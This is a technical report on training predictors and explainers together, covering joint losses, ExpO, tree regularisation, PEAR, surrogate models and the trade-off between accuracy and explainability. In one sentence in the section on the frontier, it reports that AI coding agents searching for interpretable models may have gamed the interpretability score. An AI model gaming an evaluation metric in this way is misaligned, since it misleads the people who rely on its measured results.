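# Training predictors and explainers together: trading accuracy for explainability, and the risks

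## What it means to train a predictor and an explainer together

Joint training of a predictor and an explainer is a machine learning technique for producing models whose outputs people can explain. The predictor does the task, such as classifying an image, solving a problem or scoring a loan application. The explainer is a second module that explains the predictor's output, for example with a simple formula, a selection of the input words or a short text. Both modules learn at the same time and against one objective, which includes a penalty for outputs that the explainer explains badly. Because this penalty also changes the predictor, the resulting model is typically easier to explain than one trained for accuracy alone, and sometimes less accurate.

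These methods attract interest because neural networks are opaque. A network computes its output from a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why it produced that output. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) tie this problem to accountability, because someone responsible for a medical or financial decision needs grounds for relying on a network's recommendation.

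Suppose a bank trains a network on past loans to predict the probability that an applicant will repay, based on income, existing debt, years in the current job and a few dozen other fields. If a rejected applicant asks why, the bank could answer with a linear formula that matches the network for similar applicants, subtracting points for each missed payment and adding points for each year of steady work. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, call this local interpretability, because it concerns one decision and not the model's behaviour as a whole.

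### The joint loss

Training adjusts parameters so as to lower a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse. Write θ for the predictor's parameters and φ for the explainer's. The prediction loss compares the predictor's outputs with the truth, here whether past borrowers repaid. The explanation loss measures how badly the explainer accounts for the predictor. For the bank it can be the average squared gap between the network's score and the formula's score. Joint training then minimises

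L(θ, φ) = L_pred(θ) + λ · L_exp(θ, φ)

over θ and φ together, where the trade-off weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts.

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) defines the general problem as finding the pair of models that minimizes the sum of a prediction loss and an interpretability loss. Published versions often split the interpretability loss into several terms. This paper's version puts separate weights on disagreement between the two models' outputs, input information lost in the explanation, and explanations that use too many attributes at once.

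The most important feature of the formula is that θ appears in both terms. Suppose the bank's network has learned a sharp jump in the score for applicants who changed jobs within the past year and also have a mortgage. No linear formula can reproduce this jump, so the explanation loss is high. The explainer can close part of the gap by adjusting its coefficients. The predictor can close the rest by flattening the jump, and the gradient of the joint loss pushes it to do so. Flattening the jump reduces accuracy if the jump reflected how people really repay, but not if it was noise.

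λ works as a price. Imagine a jagged network with a prediction loss of 0.20 and an explanation loss of 0.10, and a smooth one with 0.22 and 0.02. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.210 and 0.222, and training favours the jagged network. At λ = 1 they are 0.30 and 0.24, and it favours the smooth one. The switch comes at λ = 0.25, where the 0.02 of extra prediction loss exactly pays for the 0.08 of explanation loss saved.

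### Post hoc explanation and models that are simple by design

To explain its network post hoc, the bank trains the network for accuracy, freezes θ, and then adjusts only φ. This guarantees that the network's accuracy stays the same, which Parekh and colleagues consider the main attraction of the approach. The drawback is that the network can't be changed to make it easier to explain. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* that post hoc methods usually offer no recourse if the explanations are poor.

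Moving from post hoc to joint training can take only a small change in procedure. *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* (2025), a paper on predicting software faults, starts from distillation, in which a simple model learns to copy a fixed complex one. It then also trains the complex model, by adding that model's prediction error to the loss.

A model that is simple by design, such as a short list of rules or a linear formula with five terms, needs no separate explainer. It is its own explanation, so there is no gap between the model and its explanation to penalise. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use only such models. In one of her examples, a three-rule model that predicts rearrest from age and number of past crimes matched the accuracy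 of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that needs more than 130 inputs.

So design for simplicity rules out complicated predictors before training starts, while joint training allows them but penalises them. Researchers classify joint training differently. Ras and colleagues put it under "intrinsic" methods, together with other networks built to explain themselves. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, treat it as a separate paradigm because the explanation method can be identical to a post hoc one, with only the predictor changed. Rahman and colleagues also list it separately, but say it requires correct explanations as training data. Explainers that learn to reproduce human-written reasons do need such data, but the loss above does not, because it compares the explainer with the predictor.

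### An explainer that imitates the predictor

In the most basic arrangement, the explainer receives the same input as the predictor and is trained to produce the same output by a simpler method. The system uses the predictor's output as its final answer.

*Training Deep Models to be Explained with Fewer Examples* (Iwata and Yoshikawa, 2021) trains a predictor together with an explainer that explains each prediction by pointing to training examples. A bank, for example, might say "this application resembles these ten past borrowers, and most of them defaulted". Both models share the body of one network, which turns an input into a list of features. The predictor adds a final layer of weights. The explainer gives each training example a weight and takes a weighted sum of the examples' similarities to the new case. The explanation loss changes the shared body, the predictor's final layer and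 the explainer's example weights. A separate penalty keeps the number of examples small.

They compared this with two alternatives on four small data sets, using four-layer networks. When they trained the predictor first and fitted the explainer afterwards, accuracy was high, but explainers limited to few examples often disagreed with the predictor. When they used the explainer itself as the predictor, agreement was perfect by construction, but accuracy was low. Joint training achieved high agreement and accuracy comparable to the first method's. Raising λ generally lowered accuracy. The data sets are tiny by current standards (the smallest has 214 samples of glass), but the comparison isolates how letting θ change can help.

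An explainer doesn't need lasting parameters of its own. Plumb and colleagues fit a new linear formula around each training point at every step, then use its misfit with the predictor to update only the predictor's parameters, θ.

### A prediction that passes through the explanation

Here the explainer runs first, and the predictor receives only the explainer's output. The bank's explainer might select three of forty fields, and the predictor would have to score the applicant from those three. Or the explainer might translate the application into named concepts, such as "steady income" and "heavy debt", and the predictor would work from those.

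*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the two losses used in the concept version. A concept loss compares the explainer's concept values with labels from people or an annotation system, and it changes only the part of the model that runs from input to concepts. A prediction loss compares the final answer with the truth, and it changes both the explainer and the predictor when they train together. When the explainer selects inputs instead, a penalty on the size of the selection changes the selector, and the prediction loss changes both the selector and the predictor.

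When the two are trained together, the prediction loss shapes the explanation directly, which does not happen when the explainer is only trained to imitate. The predictor also has to use the explainer's output. But training also rewards the explainer for including whatever helps the predictor, even a code for the answer itself (label encoding).

Some of these models still let predictions partly bypass the explanation. In the language model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained, the score for each candidate word is exactly the sum of one contribution from each concept and a residual that no named concept covers. The residual keeps accuracy up, and its size shows how much of a prediction the concepts leave unexplained.

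### An explanation written for a checker

Another test of an explanation is whether a checker, either a person or a weaker model, can use it to judge if an answer is right. At the bank, the model would write a memo supporting its decision, and a junior clerk would have to judge from the memo whether the decision is right.

*The Explanation Game* (2020) describes an early relative of this set-up. A text classifier makes a decision, an explainer selects words from the input as a message, and a deliberately simple model, the "layperson", tries to recover the decision from the message. The loss is −log p(ŷ | m), where m is the message and ŷ is the classifier's decision, right or wrong. Training updates the explainer and the layperson, which acts as a checker, but keeps the classifier fixed. The experimenters also barred common function words from the messages and hid the classifier's decision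 from the explainer for part of training, which makes it harder for the explainer to send the decision in code.

Training for explainability changes the predictor when the predictor also writes the explanation, as a language model does when it writes out a worked solution. The same parameters produce the answer and the explanation, so rewarding solutions that the checker can verify changes how the model produces both. The accuracy lost this way is called the legibility tax.

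### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

All three arrangements need some measure of a good explanation, and the literature uses at least three that come apart in practice.

Fidelity is how closely the explainer's outputs match the predictor's. Plumb and colleagues measure the fidelity of an explainer g to a predictor f around an input x as the average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over nearby points x′, so a lower value means higher fidelity. For classifiers, the usual measure is the share of inputs on which both give the same class. Iwata and Yoshikawa report this share as "faithfulness", a word this report uses differently below.

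An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation the predictor used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Rudin gives the standard case of high fidelity without faithfulness. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race, although all three correlate in the American data. An explainer could therefore reproduce the model's outputs fairly accurately with a rule about race, and a judge would read, falsely, that the model predicts an arrest because the defendant is Black. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

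Changing the recorded race while holding age and record fixed exposes the error, which comparing outputs on ordinary data would miss because race is a good proxy for the other two variables there. After this intervention, the explainer's output changes but the predictor's does not. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues use such interventions to define faithfulness. An explanation is faithful, within a tolerance ξ, if the change in output it implies for an intervention differs from the observed change by at most ξ. They also require the intervention to be valid, meaning that it puts the model into a state its training covered. Otherwise the test measures how the model behaves in states it was not trained for. For full "inherent interpretability", they further require the variables named in the explanation to take part in the computation.

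A joint loss that only compares outputs therefore produces fidelity. It may also produce faithfulness, especially if the explainer works from the predictor's own hidden layers, as in the method of Parekh and colleagues, but even they do not claim to guarantee it.

A surrogate with high fidelity to a complex model can also lack the predictive accuracy that justified using that model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to regression networks. Some closely matched the network's outputs but failed to recover its advantage in predicting the data, and in several cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

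Plausibility is the easiest of these properties to get by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights because the sensible-looking ones accompany right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Testing whether people like or benefit from explanations therefore cannot establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation simpler than the model can be perfectly faithful, and they call for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no.

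### The frontier, and what control amounts to

Some available models are both less accurate and less explainable than another model, and can be set aside. The rest form the frontier, the set of models for which neither accuracy nor explainability can rise without the other falling.

*Agentic-imodels* (2026) measured the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Among existing methods, TabPFN, a pretrained network, predicted best, with a normalised rank of 0.16 (lower is better), but scored 0.17 for interpretability to an AI agent. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 for interpretability, and the most interpretable methods had ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. AI coding agents then searched for new models and found some that improved on this trade-off, including one with a rank of 0.36 and an interpretability score of 0.80. Some of the new models scored much lower on held-out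 interpretability tests than on those used in the search, so the agents may have gamed the score. Still, most of the gains carried over, which suggests that a measured trade-off reflects the best models found so far rather than a fixed limit.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. She notes that the best-known chart of this trade-off, from a funding call by the US defence research agency DARPA, is not based on data. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and being able to read the models helped her team correct the data. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful fields, such as loan records. It is compatible with a nearly flat frontier for such data, where models can be made more explainable with almost no loss of accuracy. Plumb and colleagues even found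 slightly better test accuracy along with at least 25% better fidelity.

Results for language models are less encouraging. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies networks trained with most of their weights forced to zero. These networks have no trained explainer, but they involve the same kind of trade-off between capability and interpretability. At comparable loss, the parts of the network responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. Changing the number of nonzero weights exchanged some capability for interpretability, or the reverse, while making the network wider improved the trade-off between them. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method needs substantially more computation than normal training, and it remains hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero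 weights.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs report a smaller penalty for their concept-based models: a fixed offset that did not grow over a thousandfold range of computation. They measured it by training models with and without the concept module, which is the right comparison. They also report that the finished model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times more computation. This result is harder to interpret because it mixes the effect of the concepts with that of the difference in computation.

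"Controlled" means only that the designer can choose a point on the frontier by setting λ and measure how much accuracy that choice gave up. To measure it, the designer trains the same predictor with λ = 0 and compares the two versions' accuracy on fresh data.

Minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses can miss reasonable compromises. For example, a third network might have a prediction loss of 0.215 and an explanation loss of 0.07. Neither the jagged nor the smooth network above beats it on both losses, yet no value of λ gives it the lowest total. The result also depends on how explainability is measured. If the measure is fidelity, a misleading explainer such as Rudin's race-based one scores well.

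## Training a model to be easy to approximate

An explainer that imitates the predictor can succeed only if a simple model can copy the predictor's behaviour. Several methods penalise the predictor when a simple model can't. Depending on the method, the simple model is a linear formula, a decision tree or a handful of past cases, and it has to match the predictor either around one input or across the whole data set. The reported loss of accuracy ranges from none to nearly all of what a neural network gains over a linear model. Much of this variation probably comes from how heavily each team weighted the penalty.

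### ExpO: linear explanations around each input

ExpO, short for explanation-based optimization, is the method of Plumb and colleagues. It trains a network so that tools such as LIME can explain it better. LIME is a popular post hoc explainer that perturbs one input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a linear formula to them. ExpO runs a rough version of this procedure during training. For each training input x, the steps are:

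1. Sample m points x′₁, …, x′ₘ near x.
2. Compute the network's output f(x′ⱼ) at each point.
3. Fit a linear formula with coefficients β to those outputs by least squares.
4. Add the formula's average squared error to the loss.

The penalty for x is therefore

R(f, x) = (1/m) Σⱼ (f(x′ⱼ) − β·x′ⱼ)²

and training minimises the average of L_pred + λ·R over the training inputs. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can work out how to change the network to improve the fit.

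Suppose the bank's network gives repayment probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 at three evenly spaced incomes, with all other inputs fixed. The best straight line runs through 0.467, 0.667 and 0.867, so the penalty is about 0.0022. The gradient pushes the middle score up and the outer two down, towards the line. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would incur no penalty because they lie on a straight line, even though it is steep.

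With d input features and m sampled points, the fit requires m to be at least d and takes on the order of d³ + d²m operations. Plumb and colleagues also tried a version that requires less computation because it varies only one randomly chosen feature at a time.

They tested ExpO with small networks on seven regression data sets. The table leaves out one whose target is almost exactly linear. Both results columns give squared errors, so lower is better. The explanation error is the error of LIME's formula in a small neighbourhood of each test point.

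| Data set | Prediction error, normal → ExpO | Explanation error, normal → ExpO |
|---|---|---|
| Car fuel use | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 |
| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 |
| Housing | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 |
| Music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 |
| Song release year | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 |

Explanation error fell by between 28% and 92%. The paper's headline claim of at least a 25% reduction is roughly right, although a few of its other measurements show smaller reductions. With a second explainer, MAPLE, for example, the error at the explained point fell by only about 18% on the music data. The gains in prediction are small and, except for song release years, within the standard errors over 20 trials. Accuracy at predicting deaths in hospital, a classification task, rose from 83.0% to 83.4% with the full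 method and fell to 82.0% with the version that needs less computation.

So fidelity improved a lot with no visible loss of accuracy, but how Plumb and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ matters. They tried six values, the largest of which made the penalty about a tenth as important as the prediction loss, and for each data set kept the value with the best validation loss. The results therefore show how much fidelity can improve without reducing accuracy, but little about how much accuracy is lost at very high fidelity. Heavier penalties do reduce accuracy. On breast cancer data, the team raised λ until ExpO's accuracy had dropped to that of a self-explaining neural network, which has an interpretable structure built in. MAPLE's neighbourhood error fell from 0.039 to 0.0014, well below the self-explaining network's 0.014.

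Apparently, not every method that keeps a network simple would have done the same. The team also tried the two standard penalties on the size of a network's weights, L1 and L2. On the housing data, these reduced LIME's error from 0.14 to only 0.13 and 0.12, respectively.

They then asked 60 participants to raise a model's estimate of a house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, guided by a local explanation. After the team excluded six people who were probably clicking at random, the remaining 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the normal one. Of these, 28 found ExpO's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the normal network's and 15 had no preference. The gain in fidelity therefore helped people complete the task, though the task rewards exactly what ExpO optimises, which is predicting how the output responds to small changes.

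### Short trees, and other ways to define the penalty

*Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) uses a decision tree as the explainer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, such as whether income exceeds some amount, and a person can follow a short one by hand. The paper's method, tree regularisation, fits a tree to the network's own yes-or-no predictions, then penalises the average number of tests the tree applies per input. The penalty applies to the length of the explanation, while the fitting step matches the tree to the network.

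Fitting a tree isn't differentiable, so gradient descent cannot use this penalty directly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second small network to estimate the tree's path length from all the weights of the main network. Its training data came from the weights of recent training rounds and from random weights. This worked for networks with hundreds of units, but it probably wouldn't work for a modern language model, because the second network would need an input with billions of entries.

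Wu and colleagues tested the penalty on a toy problem with 500 points scattered over a square. They split the points into two classes along a parabola and flipped some labels near the boundary to encourage overfitting. With strong tree regularisation, the network still predicted well, and its boundary was made of horizontal and vertical steps, which a small tree can copy. L1 and L2 penalties did not make the network both accurate and easy for a small tree to copy at any strength, and strong ones produced straight boundaries with poor accuracy. On medical data about sepsis and HIV, Wu and colleagues report that tree regularisation did not reduce predictive power. They also found that trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than the networks.

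One tree can be a poor summary of a whole network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) therefore adds a version in which the designer first divides the inputs into meaningful regions, and the network only has to resemble a small tree within each region.

Making a network easier for one explainer to approximate can make it harder for another. Plumb and colleagues point out that LIME explains small trees badly. A tree's output stays flat and then jumps, and a linear formula can't follow those jumps well.

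Lee and colleagues (2019) set up training on graphs and time series as a game between a predictor and an explainer. The game penalises the predictor when a simple model cannot match it locally, much as ExpO does, but it defines "locally" differently. For a graph, the term covers plausible variations of that graph, which someone with domain knowledge has to specify, and for a time series it covers a window of the series. According to Plumb and colleagues, the penalty is not differentiable, so the game needs a more complicated and less efficient two-level optimisation.

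FLINT, the framework of Parekh and colleagues described earlier, gives the explainer access to the predictor's hidden layers. An explainer with this access could match the predictor's outputs closely and still be unreadable, which is a good reason for FLINT's extra penalties on the explanation itself. With these penalties, a designer has to tune several weights instead of a single λ that trades accuracy for explainability.

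### One simple model for the whole predictor

ExpO fits a new formula around every input. A more demanding target is a single linear formula that matches the network everywhere. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos, in *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Explainability*, trained such a formula together with a network by minimising

α · L_pred + (1 − α) · (f(x) − g(x))²

averaged over the data, where f is the network and g the formula. A small α means a heavy explanation penalty. At α = 0.1, for example, the penalty counts nine times as much as the prediction loss. They varied α on five data sets. The table gives two of them, house prices in California and the Adult data (a classification task), with mismatch as the average squared gap between f and g.

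| Training | Housing: error | Housing: mismatch | Adult: accuracy | Adult: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network first, formula afterwards | 0.237 | 0.199 | 85.0% | 0.033 |
| Joint, α = 0.9 | 0.204 | 0.152 | 85.0% | 0.021 |
| Joint, α = 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.025 | 84.8% | 0.013 |
| Joint, α = 0.1 | 0.403 | 0.0006 | 83.6% | 0.001 |
| Linear model alone | 0.410 | – | 82.4% | – |

The last row is the baseline. If f and g agree perfectly, the network is a linear model and can't predict better than one. On the housing data at α = 0.1, the network has lost almost all of its advantage, so there is little reason to use it instead of the linear model. On Adult it keeps nearly half of its advantage, although that advantage was small to begin with. On a third data set, of Titanic passengers, the heavily penalised network scored 76.4%, worse than the linear model's 77.4%.

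A light penalty did no harm on the housing data and may have helped. It also improved LIME's local explanations in most settings, but erratically. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos suggest the improvement was erratic because their loss does not account for local behaviour.

Acun and Nasraoui, in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*, ran a similar experiment, except that their explainer, a sparse logistic regression, also learns from the true labels. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a million film ratings, the predictor alone scored 0.8078 and the explainer alone 0.7882. Joint training at λ = 0.5 gave the predictor 0.8036 and raised the fidelity score from 0.8875 to 0.9484. At λ = 1 the predictor scored 0.7924 and fidelity reached 0.9868. Training at λ = 0.5 thus achieved about three-fifths of the gain in fidelity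 while losing about a fifth of the predictor's original lead over the explainer. Raising λ to 1 achieved the rest of the gain but lost more than half of that original lead. In a variant where a white-box model guides the predictor without joint optimisation, the predictor scored slightly lower at λ = 1, with 0.7896, barely above the explainer alone.

On their credit data, the AUC rose with λ, from 0.7591 at λ = 0.01 to 0.7743 at λ = 1. This rise probably overstates how much explainability improves prediction. The predictor with no penalty scored 0.7703, so the gain at λ = 1 was only 0.004. A weight as small as 0.01 should hardly have changed the AUC, so the low score at λ = 0.01 probably has some other cause.

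The simple model can also be a set of past cases, as in Iwata and Yoshikawa's method, described earlier. On 1,000 images from ten classes, the penalty that limits the number of cases led the explainer to pick one representative image per class. Without the penalty, the explainer picked several images from some classes and none from others.

With any explainer of this kind, a user can run both models on a new case and see whether they agree, even without knowing the right answer. The bank could hold back an explanation whenever its explainer and its network disagree.

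### Training two explainers to agree

Post hoc explainers often disagree about which features mattered for a prediction. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, treat that disagreement as the thing to penalise. Their method, PEAR, uses two explainers that score each feature from gradients, meaning how fast the output changes as the feature changes. Grad takes the gradient at the input itself, and IntGrad averages it along a path leading to the input. The loss is

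(1 − λ) · L_pred + λ · L_disagree

where L_disagree falls as the two lists of scores become more correlated. It combines the correlation of the raw scores with that of their ranks, because two lists can match closely on one and poorly on the other.

They trained networks with three hidden layers on three data sets with six or seven features each: bank marketing, California housing (here as a yes-or-no task) and electricity. These are the test accuracies for the mix of correlations that they used in most experiments:

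| Data set | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 79.1% | 79.3% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 74.4% |
| California housing | 84.9% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 73.3% |

At λ = 0.5, the network lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy on California housing and 1.2 on electricity. The first loss was about half of its 3.3-point advantage over a linear model, and the second was about 15% of its 8-point advantage. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss of accuracy acceptable if the model still beats the linear one, and they write that all their models do. But in their full results, accuracy on California housing with raw scores only and λ = 0.5 was 80.3%, below the linear model's 81.5%.

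In return, the explainers agreed more often. On California housing at λ = 0.5, Grad and IntGrad put pairs of features in the same order 96% of the time, up from 87%. Agreement also rose between explainers that were not used in training. For LIME and SmoothGrad, it went from 56% to 79%.

Two explainers can agree and both be uninformative. To check for this, the team added random features to the data and counted how often an explainer ranked at least one of them among its top five. With LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1%. Most of the other results were similar or better, but the rate for SHAP, another popular explainer, rose from 8.7% to 20.4% on California housing. The check makes it unlikely that the explainers have become uninformative in general, but it can't show that they now rank the real features correctly.

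PEAR does not seem to increase agreement between explainers simply by making the network more linear. That was a plausible explanation, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so Grad and IntGrad would agree. To test it, the team took flat slices through the input space, each passing through three data points, and measured how well a linear formula fitted the network's raw output on them. The fit improved as λ rose. They then made other networks more linear with weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training. The linear fit improved by a similar amount, but agreement between explainers hardly changed.

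So PEAR pushes networks towards linearity, but becoming somewhat more linear doesn't fully explain the gain in agreement. One possible reason is that the slices pass through points that may lie far apart, while the explainers depend on finer detail. A network could look more linear across a slice and still have gradients that vary a lot between nearby points.

### Weights, constraints and multi-objective training

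Nearly all of these methods balance accuracy against explainability with a weighted sum, which is easy to implement, but the weights are hard to interpret. ExpO's heaviest standard setting weighted the penalty a tenth as much as the prediction loss, PEAR's weighted it three times as much, and the joint surrogate's nine times. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the penalties measure different things on different scales, but they help explain why ExpO seems to lose no accuracy and the joint surrogate seems to lose a lot. A designer can't know in advance how much accuracy a given value of the weight λ will sacrifice, and has to train a model for each candidate value.

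Minimising a weighted sum also cannot reach every model on the frontier. If each available model is plotted as a point, with prediction loss on one axis and explanation loss on the other, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and λ sets its slope. Minimising the total means moving this line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching a model. Each model on a part of the frontier that bulges towards the origin minimises the total for some value of λ. If the frontier has a dent, no value of λ selects the models inside it, because the last model the line touches is always on one of the dent's edges.

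The three networks from the earlier example show this:

| Network | Prediction loss | Explanation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Jagged | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.215 | 0.07 |
| Smooth | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The middle network has a lower total than the jagged one only if λ is above 0.5, since it must make up 0.015 of prediction loss with 0.03 of explanation loss. It has a lower total than the smooth one only if λ is below 0.1. No λ meets both conditions. Someone who raises λ gradually would see the best network stay jagged for a while and then switch to smooth. (Gradient descent doesn't always find the lowest total, so real training might still land on the middle network by luck.)

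Whether missing the middle network matters depends on the use. If the bank picked the jagged or the smooth network at random for each applicant, its average losses would be 0.21 and 0.06, both lower than the middle network's. But two applicants with identical records could then get different decisions, so the bank would have good reason to prefer one consistent model.

A designer can reach the middle network with a constraint, by minimizing prediction loss among models whose explanation loss is at most some limit ε. Setting ε = 0.07 rules out the jagged network and selects the middle one. The limit is also easy to interpret, for example as how far the explainer's score may differ from the network's on average. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos propose this constrained approach as future work.

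The usual way to enforce the limit is to raise λ while the model exceeds it and lower λ once the model complies. In a dent, this can make training swing between the jagged and smooth networks, because no single λ makes the middle one the best. It helps to add a squared penalty, c · (L_exp − ε)², to the prediction loss whenever L_exp exceeds ε. With c = 20, the totals for the jagged, middle and smooth networks are 0.218, 0.215 and 0.22, so the middle one is lowest.

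Multi-objective training does away with a fixed weight. Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025), in *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, compute a new weight at every step. They first improve the linear explainer while holding the network fixed. Then they take the gradients of the two losses with respect to the network's parameters, g_pred and g_exp, and choose the α between 0 and 1 that makes

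‖α · g_pred + (1 − α) · g_exp‖²

as small as possible. A small enough step against this combined gradient lowers both losses. If the combination is zero, no small change improves both, and training stops.

Suppose g_pred = (1, 0) and g_exp = (0, 2). The solution is α = 0.8, and the combined gradient is (0.8, 0.4). A small step against it reduces both losses at the same rate, even though g_exp is twice as long as g_pred. With a fixed weight, the longer gradient can dominate. The drawback is that the designer no longer chooses a point on the frontier. The result depends on where training starts and the path it takes.

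Charalampakos and colleagues compared this method with three others: training the explainer afterwards, an equally weighted sum, and a form of distillation. In the distillation method, a copy of an accurate network is trained to be explainable but is penalized for departing from the original's outputs. F1 is an accuracy score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Lower is better for errors and mismatch.

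| Data set and measure | Explainer afterwards | Equal weights | Distillation | Multi-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: error | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Power: mismatch | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0009 |
| Adult: F1 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Adult: mismatch | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Housing: error | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Housing: mismatch | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.014 |
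| MAGIC: F1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| MAGIC: mismatch | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00003 |

Multi-objective training matched or beat equal weights on every row. The table doesn't fully support the abstract's claim of fidelity improvements above 99% for less than 3% absolute loss of accuracy. The improvement is about 95% on the housing and power data, and the F1 score dropped by four points on MAGIC. The team also tried nine fixed weights. Only extreme ones reached similar fidelity, and they reduced accuracy much more. This could be because the frontier curves inward or only because training with fixed weights stopped short of it, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

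The mismatch figures for Adult and MAGIC imply that the network's output typically differs from the linear formula's by about half a percentage point or less, so the formula should classify almost as well as the network. Yet the linear models that the team trained directly on the data scored only 0.72 on Adult and 0.78 on MAGIC, four or five points below the networks. Better training might have improved those linear models, in which case the networks' advantage over a linear model is smaller than these scores suggest.

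In a further test, the team trained the predictor and explainer at the same time but each only on its own loss, so the explanation penalty did not affect the predictor. The mismatch on the housing data was 0.31, the same as with an explainer trained afterwards. The improvement on this data therefore comes from changing the predictor, not from training the two models at the same time.

In the paper's table, distillation kept the original accuracy on all four data sets and still cut the mismatch by about 60% to 90%. On the power data it beat equal weights on both measures, and on Adult and MAGIC it had the better F1 score with the same mismatch. The paper presents distillation as inferior, but it looks like the better choice for a designer who starts with an accurate network and must keep all of that accuracy.

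## Why the pressure favours simpler computations, and when it costs accuracy

A penalty for being hard to explain makes a network simpler because the explainer itself is simple. Whether the network also becomes less accurate depends on the task. The argument that it will has three premises:

1. The explainer can express only some functions, such as straight lines or short decision trees.
2. The explanation loss grows with whatever the predictor does beyond those functions.
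3. The task rewards some of what lies beyond them.

If all three conditions hold, the model with the lowest joint loss is less accurate than a model trained for accuracy alone, at least when λ is large enough to matter.

Part of this conclusion holds for any task. Let θ₀ be the parameters with the lowest prediction loss and θ* the parameters with the lowest joint loss. By definition, the prediction loss at θ* is at least as high as at θ₀. Since the joint loss at θ* is no higher than at θ₀, the explanation loss at θ* can't be higher either. The penalty can therefore make the model easier to explain and worsen its fit to the training data, but it can't have the opposite effect on either.

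A designer could remove the pressure by making the explainer as flexible as the predictor, but then nobody could read the explanation. The penalty can also miss some of the complexity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of softmax linear units, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete so that each responds to fewer things. The layer looked simpler where the constraint applied, but much of the complexity survived because the losing neurons still carried many mixed signals at low strength, which a later normalisation step could amplify.

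Researchers disagree mainly about whether computations too complex for a simple explainer to express improve accuracy on real tasks. An artificial task where they clearly do shows how much accuracy can be lost by favouring simpler ones.

### A parabola and a straight line

Suppose the correct output is x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The predictor is f(x) = ax² + b, which is perfect when a = 1 and b = 0. The explainer can be any straight line.

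The best straight line through a parabola on this range is flat, at the parabola's average height. The explanation loss is therefore the variance of ax². Since x⁴ averages 1/5 and x² averages 1/3, the variance of x² is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, and the explanation loss is a²·4/45. By the same reasoning, the prediction loss is (1 − a)²·4/45 once b takes its best value, (1 − a)/3. The joint loss is

L = (4/45) · [(1 − a)² + λa²]

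and setting its derivative to zero gives a = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | a | Prediction loss | Explanation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0889 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.0007 | 0.0735 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0222 | 0.0222 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0735 | 0.0007 |

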